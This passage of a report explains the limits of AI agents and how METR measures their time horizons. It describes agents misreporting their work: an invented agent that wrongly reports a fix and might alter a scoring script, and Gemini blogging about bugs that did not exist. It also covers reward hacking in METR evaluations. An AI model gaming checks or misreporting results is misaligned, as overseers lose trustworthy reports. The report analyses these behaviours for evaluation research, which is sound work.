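# The limits of current AI agents, and whether better coding will remove them

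## What an AI agent is, and what counts as a limit on one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or starting a program. Software around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. The most widely used agents write software, and the companies that build them now use them for their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company has a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But agents fail at much shorter tasks when the instructions are vague, the surroundings are messy or the result is hard to check.

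Why do agents that can finish days of programming fail at shorter work of this kind? Will better coding remove those failures, or will they remain and determine how fast research proceeds?

### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how the harness works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The harness first assembles a prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the environment (the current folder and permissions) and the user's request. A tool is any operation the harness can perform for the model, such as running a command or searching the web.

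The harness sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a tool call or an ordinary message to the user. A tool call is a piece of text that requests an operation, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness performs the operation, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message. One attempt from instruction to stop is a run, and the record of its steps is the trajectory.

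Because Codex resends the history at every step, the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. To avoid this, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter substitute past a set threshold. In an early version, the substitute was a summary written by the model. The current version includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation. If the substitute omits a detail, the model can't use it unless the agent rereads the file it came from.

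A run ends with a closing message from the agent. Bolin's example is a note that the agent has added the file the user asked for. The basic loop doesn't compare that note with what is on the disk. A harness can add checks, such as running tests before it accepts the message, but somebody has to write the tests, and for much research it is unclear what the test would be.

### An example: the training run that got worse

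The following example is invented but realistic. A team is training a language model, a job that takes two weeks on a large cluster of chips. Every few hours the training software scores the unfinished model on problems kept out of the training data. This week's run is scoring worse than last week's did at the same point, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why and fix it.

The real cause is a restart after the run crashed on its third day. A fault in the data-loading code sent the run back to the beginning of the training text, so the model has been learning from the same material twice. The team had also raised the learning rate that week, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. That change is more noticeable than the restart, but it is harmless.

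1. The agent reads the logs. They run to millions of lines, far more than the context window holds, so it searches for keywords and reads fragments. The line that records the restart may never come up, or compaction may drop it an hour later.
2. It forms a hypothesis. The learning rate is a plausible suspect. A careful engineer would ask what else differed between the two weeks and look for evidence that could clear the suspect; the agent may settle on the first explanation that fits.
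3. It changes the code. Lowering the learning rate takes one line. A larger edit could break something elsewhere, or alter the scoring script so that the score rises and the model is no better.
4. It reruns the training. A full rerun would take days of expensive computing, so the agent runs the first two hours. Nothing crashes in two hours, so the fault stays hidden. The score comes out slightly higher than before, by a margin that chance alone could produce.
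5. It reports that the learning rate was the cause and that the fix works. The loop ends there.

Each step looks reasonable to someone who skims the trajectory. The team will find out after the next crash.

### What "long" means

The length of this task can be measured by the time a human would need, the number of steps in the agent's run, or the elapsed time from instruction to report. An engineer who knows the system might need half a day. The agent might make eighty tool calls and take three hours, two of them spent waiting for the rerun.

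The time an agent runs, the number of steps it takes and the time a person would need for the same work can easily differ. An agent can write in minutes a program that would take a person a day, while two days of waiting for a training run may be a single step. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, mentions a run on its MirrorCode benchmark in which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. The 19 days are elapsed time and do not, on their own, show how long a programmer would have needed. According to OpenAI, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. That figure counts the hours agents were running, so it does not mean that agents did the work of three researchers for each human one.

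Researchers who measure agents usually define task length as the time a human would need to do the task. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in this sense, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. The number of steps also matters, because each step is another chance to go wrong and adds text to the context window. Elapsed time mostly affects cost and how soon anyone learns that a run has failed.

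### Inability, blind spots and bottlenecks

"The agent can't do it" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

The most obvious kind of limit is inability, where the agent attempts the task and visibly fails. For example, the program does not run, or the agent reports that it could not find the cause. Inability is usually partial, and an agent that fails nine times in ten may still be useful if failed attempts are cheap and easy to recognise.

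A blind spot is an error that the agent makes and does not detect, so it reports success or carries on. The invented agent that blames the learning rate has one. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a real case from AI Village, a website where several models operate computers in pursuit of a shared or competing goal. While the models were trying to sell merchandise, Google's Gemini wrote a blog post about the technical bugs that had held it back, including a "publish" button that did not respond. According to an editor's note on the post, all but one of the bugs were not real, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place. A person who trusted the post would have tried to repair a working website. Blind spots add work because somebody has to check the agent's successes as well as its failures.

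A bottleneck is the step that sets the pace of a whole process, so speeding up the other steps helps little. If the only convincing test of a fix is a three-day rerun, an agent that writes the fix in one minute instead of ten saves nine minutes out of three days. The bottleneck may be something agents do badly, or it may be a shortage of chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says computing power may become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

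### Training on checkable tasks

Agents are good at changing code partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a coding task, the scoring rule can be a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and compare what it does with what it should do. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the average score over a very large number of attempts, and nobody has to read the code. Since an attempt can be a whole agent run, training also affects how the agent searches, edits and retries.

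This works for checkable tasks, whose results a program can quickly judge right or wrong. The tasks must also be of the right difficulty, because if every attempt scores 0, there is no better attempt to reinforce. Toner attributes the fast progress in mathematics and code to reliable reward signals. She contrasts these fields with business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a strategy worked, and event planning, where it is hard to say what to reward.

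Toner says code has another advantage, because a code base is text and can go straight into the context window. She contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the finances of a research centre at Georgetown University. The job involves using several awkward web portals, working from guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Toner doesn't consider it the peak of human intellectual ability, but much of what it requires isn't in any file an agent could open.

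It is less clear how far companies can widen the set of checkable tasks. In the training-run example, which looks hard to grade, a company could plant faults in old runs, keep a record of them and reward agents for naming the right one. Diagnosis would then be checkable, at least for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. It is difficult to imagine a similar way to check a decision about whether a line of research deserves the next two years of work.

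### Jagged ability

Ability this uneven is usually called "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the term to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which the tasks AI could do did not match the ones people considered easy.

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, define jaggedness relative to people. Humans are uneven too, so a model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. For each task i, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

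z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores across all tasks, after extreme values are capped (at 3 in either direction, for example). A model that beats people by the same margin on every task has a J of 0. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average on the same tasks, and J fell to 0.91. Two tasks are too few to show much beyond how the formula works, though the visual puzzle scores do show how quickly a particular weakness can fade.

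New weaknesses may appear as old ones are fixed. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make models more jagged, because it improves them towards specific goals, but they give no measurements. Toner expects the unevenness to last as AI improves, though she thinks AI could still eventually overtake people at most things. Tests of recent models have not settled the question. Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, in a November 2026 report listed in *Our latest work* (2026). None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of overall capability.

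Experts also find it hard to predict where the weak points will be. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, which lists debugging and monitoring training runs among the easier tasks to automate, and analysing results among the harder ones. Monitoring had a 79% success rate in OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as the interviews would suggest. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, the reverse of what the interviews would suggest. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the analysis tasks counted may have been the easy ones.

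### Where coding sits in AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. The model for it is O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. The tasks fall into six phases:

- Decide: which projects to start or continue, and where resources go
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
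- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). It calls the ratings subjective and the list a first attempt, and it acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

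Coding belongs mainly to the Build phase. Other phases also use code, such as scripts for an evaluation or charts for an analysis, but there it serves another purpose. In the training-run example, watching and repeating the run belong to Run, working out the cause to Analyse, the edit to Build, and the report to Communicate. Only the edit is coding in the ordinary sense, and the failure happened before the agent reached it.

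OpenAI used the same six phases to classify the text that its researchers' coding agents produced. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. This small share is weak evidence of what agents can do, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence. Owen's interviewees also spent relatively little time on high-level planning, though they considered it crucial to a project's productivity. OpenAI also says directly that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

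## Time horizon: measuring how long a task agents can finish

Lists of research tasks show where agents help, but they don't provide a common scale for comparing an agent from 2024 with one from 2026. The best-known such scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the method. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot of the results the most famous chart in AI and warns that it might soon be obsolete.

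### Collecting tasks and timing people

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced it in January to replace the original suite of 170. The suite combines 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and the five problems of RE-Bench, which involve improving a piece of machine-learning work. The shortest tasks take a person about a second. The longest take between 20 and 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

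Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running estimates, describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate, so they are checkable in the sense used above. A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

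METR then hires professionals in the relevant field to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no successful attempt for a task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

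### Running the agents

A model needs a harness to attempt a task, and METR chooses one by trying the model on a small set of development tasks. The options include Codex, whose loop the previous section described. METR then runs the agent several times on every task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. The tracker page gives six runs per task, while the March note gives eight as typical. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail.

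The scores need checking before use because an agent may pass by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding and copying the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. METR searches the runs for reward hacking with language models, keywords and manual inspection, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score of a flagged run. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

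The choice of harness can affect the result too. When METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to an open-source framework called Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. Two of the five, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the expanded suite, the three models METR compared had almost the same results in both.

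### From passes and fails to a horizon

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. It assumes that an agent's chance of success p depends on task length t as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near 1 for very short tasks and falls towards 0 for very long ones. For each agent, the two unknowns are the task length h at which the curve crosses 50% and the slope β, which controls how steeply success falls around that point. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty.

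The formula is easier to use when rewritten in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

A hypothetical agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has 4 to 1 odds of finishing a one-hour task, which is an 80% chance of success. Its odds are even on a four-hour task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on a 16-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Halving β while keeping h the same flattens the curve. The agent still succeeds half the time at four hours, but it does better at 16 hours (33%) and worse at one hour (67%). Its 80% horizon drops to 15 minutes.

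For any success rate p, the horizon is:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so a flat curve puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% one. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6. The next section covers why the curve is so flat.

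METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four independent tasks, which keeps a cluster of near-duplicates from dominating the fit. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data and refits the curve. The spread of the refitted horizons gives the confidence interval. This interval reflects how much the result depends on which tasks were in the suite, but it leaves out errors in the human times.

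### The series from 2025 to spring 2026

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on the expanded suite. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
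| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

On the new suite, estimates for the old models fell and those for the new ones mostly rose, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. For the trend since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

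Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Some of the steepening came from changing the tasks, which changed the measured rate even for models that already existed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

The January figures also contained an error. METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly flatter than the data warranted. Most of the data for a strong model comes from tasks it can do, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and makes the horizon too high. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026 and reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The penalty had also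 generally made the 80% horizons too low.

Under the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

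On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded suite nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks left that the best agents fail.

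### Why the highest estimates are so uncertain

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to a set threshold, so estimating it requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The suite had few tasks longer than Opus 4.6's horizon. The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human completion times for only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

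METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's best-guess length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take three hours or twenty. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because picking the tasks listed as longest also picks many whose length was overestimated. An agent that completes them will look better than it is.

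Since no one can remove the errors in the task lengths, METR estimated their effect by adding more random noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, counting every task above eight hours as exactly eight, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

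A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of runs on one of the four and in every run on the other three. Because the tasks are public, a model could have seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems generally. Even if the scores are legitimate, the headline figure depends heavily on how many optimisation problems the suite contains.

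The choice of curve adds another source of error. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them, and a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

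METR found that the results of reasonable choices generally stay inside the published intervals, largely because those intervals are wide. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact. The longer trend is much more certain. The time horizon grew about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for Opus 4.6, and none of the corrections above is nearly large enough to account for that growth.

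### How one scoring decision moved an estimate from 11 hours to over 270

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how to count the runs in which the model had cheated. It was about 11 hours with one method and over 270 hours with another.

An invented example shows how a single decision can do this. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it passes honestly in 45% of runs and by cheating in another 22%.

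- If a cheating run counts as a failure, the success rate at 16 hours is 45%. A logistic curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 11 hours.
- If it counts as a success, the rate at 16 hours is about 67%. The curve is now so flat that it does not cross 50% until 256 hours.

The first crossing lies between the two task lengths, so the data are enough to estimate it reasonably well. The second lies at sixteen times the length of the longest task in the example, and only the assumed shape of the curve determines where it falls. An estimate of 270 hours has the same weakness, because METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. It is not evidence that the model could do seven weeks of a person's work.

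Counting cheating as failure seems the better rule for most purposes, because someone who asks for working software and gets a program that passes the tests without working hasn't received what they asked for. But the rule can understate ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, and the run doesn't show whether it could. Agents may cheat mostly when they are stuck, so discarding the cheating runs could make them look more reliable than they are.

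### The update of November 2026

METR published its next large revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from evaluations of public models on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update addresses the shortage of hard tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

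Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot, or an eightfold increase in a year. That falls between the two recent doubling times from January, 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. Because the tasks have now changed again, a slightly different rate on the new suite would be poor evidence that progress had sped up or slowed down. The update does suggest that the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 did not appear just because the old suite was running out of hard tasks.

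Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Paying several professionals to spend an afternoon on the same task is affordable, but paying each of them for a month usually isn't, and some would give up before finishing. As the suite adds longer tasks, it has to rely more on estimates of how long the work would take.

### What the number does not say

A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, not how long an agent works unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and can often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

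The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied between runs. Retrying a failed task therefore often doesn't help, but a user who could tell these groups apart in advance would get much more out of the agent than the 50% suggests.

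An agent's time horizon depends heavily on which people are timed. METR's contractors see a task for the first time, as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who has worked on the same code for years already knows where things are and what has been tried, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing equivalent work in their own job. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than eight hours. But according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR let the people it timed on RE-Bench use language models, which would make the tasks look shorter and the agents' horizons lower than if those people had worked unaided.

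The tasks are also cleaner than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of them extremely unrealistic and notes that Kwa and colleagues themselves listed five systematic differences from real tasks, beginning with automatic scoring. The 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A program can pass every test even if a colleague would refuse to merge it, and METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

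These differences limit what the trend can predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can finish. Data from inside AI companies, which a later section examines, at least partly support him. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work, although it found similar exponential growth in several other fields. In software, however, agents can finish long projects when progress is easy to verify. METR's *June 2026 progress report*, which draws on information about how AI companies use agents, finds that they complete such projects that would take human experts days or weeks, including reimplementing an existing program and finding security flaws.

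### What a success costs

A pass counts the same in the time horizon whether the agent spent five dollars or five hundred. This matters less on short coding tasks, where running the agent usually costs little compared with a professional's wage. But research experiments can be expensive, and an agent may use a lot of computing power on failed attempts.

METR has proposed a separate measure for this, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compares how much an agent and a person each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to be cheaper for small, easy gains, but people tend to become cheaper as the budget grows and the gains get harder. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same. This budget includes human labour, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments.

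The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Opus 4.6 to estimate how much work each improvement took. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and the contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

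Six models then started from a highly optimised version of the program, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Careful verification showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 improved the program by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a person's time, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the time horizons. The speedrun already included two years of other people's best ideas, so each further gain was unusually hard to find, and the experiments took up part of the budget. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since the test and may do better. Still, the results show that a long time horizon isn't enough to make an agent a cheap researcher, because failed experiments also cost money.

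## Why success falls as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and it is also more likely to include something the agent can't do at all. Both effects produce similar curves of success rate against task length, so a falling curve alone doesn't show whether an agent needs to make fewer mistakes or needs a new ability.

### Independent steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is p^n. At 99% per step, success falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9% it takes about 693. The number of steps at which the success rate reaches s is:

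n = ln s / ln p

When p is close to 1, this length is almost exactly proportional to one over the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lets the agent do tasks ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

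The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the run and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the dictionary and each turn supplied the next word, so the model needed no outside knowledge or plan.

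The main test used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would give that result, but these models started near 100%, so their accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

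To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the growing length of the text did some harm. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. This may be because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text with many mistakes.

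Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because the prompt left out the models' reasoning from earlier turns. For models that did not reason, removing old turns from the prompt helped, while asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

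Another test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, these results would correspond to per-step success rates of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, which are so close that a test of single additions would barely separate the models.

Current agents generally reason before they act, so the simple form of self-conditioning is probably less of a problem for them. But Sinha and colleagues also found it on more realistic agent benchmarks. Their main measure counts every mistake as final, whereas a coding agent can run a test, see that it fails and fix the code.

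### The constant-hazard model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured progress through a task by the time a human would need for the same work, as METR does. His model uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that a run that has not yet failed will fail in the next short stretch of work. He proposed that this rate, λ, is roughly constant for each agent.

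The success curve follows from the step model. Divide a task of length t into n short stretches, each with a chance λt/n of failure. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, and as the stretches get shorter this approaches:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

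The model also fixes the relation between the 80% and 50% horizons:

- At the 80% horizon, e^(−λt) = 0.8, so t = −ln(0.8)/λ = 0.223/λ.
- At the 50% horizon, e^(−λt) = 0.5, so t = −ln(0.5)/λ = 0.693/λ.
- Dividing the first by the second gives 0.223/0.693, or about 0.32.

The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon for both good and bad agents, because λ cancels out of the ratio. An agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

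Ord compared the prediction with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Measured ratios

The ratios for later models are lower. The table uses METR's estimates, as reported by Ord, by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, by The Decoder and by METR itself. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated from METR's noise-adjusted estimate of 1 hour 16 minutes, which is 9% higher.

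| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-hazard model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Taken literally, the table shows agents that can finish increasingly long tasks but whose reliability lags further behind. Some of that decline is an artefact, because the figures for the first four models predate METR's correction of the penalty that flattened its curves. Zhao (2026) fitted the public data separately in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and found steeper curves for o3 and GPT-5. Their slopes imply ratios of about 0.27 and 0.29, close to Ord's prediction.

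METR had already made the correction when it estimated the ratio for Opus 4.6, so the correction doesn't explain that ratio. But the ratio rose to more than 0.2 when METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. These failures don't fit the constant-hazard model well, since an agent that can work for hours should almost never fail in the first minute. People also make occasional mistakes on trivial tasks, so one of METR's alternative curves allows a 0.5% chance of failure on tasks of any length.

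The differences between models may also be mostly noise. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, a single slope shared by all models predicted better than a separate slope for each. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a ratio of about 0.19, and METR's noise-adjusted estimates with several curves and sets of tasks range from 0.17 to 0.23. So the ratio for recent agents is probably nearer to one fifth than to one tenth, but one fifth is still well below Ord's 0.32.

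Success rates on research tasks inside OpenAI also fall gradually. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, the rate for the longer tasks would be only 21%.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

A low ratio can arise even if the hazard rate is constant on every task. Ord noted in his 2025 paper that some tasks may be harder than others per hour of human work, and that averaging over them would make the hazard rate appear to fall.

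Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.01 an hour and the other half have a hazard of 1 an hour, whatever their length. The overall success rate is:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−t)

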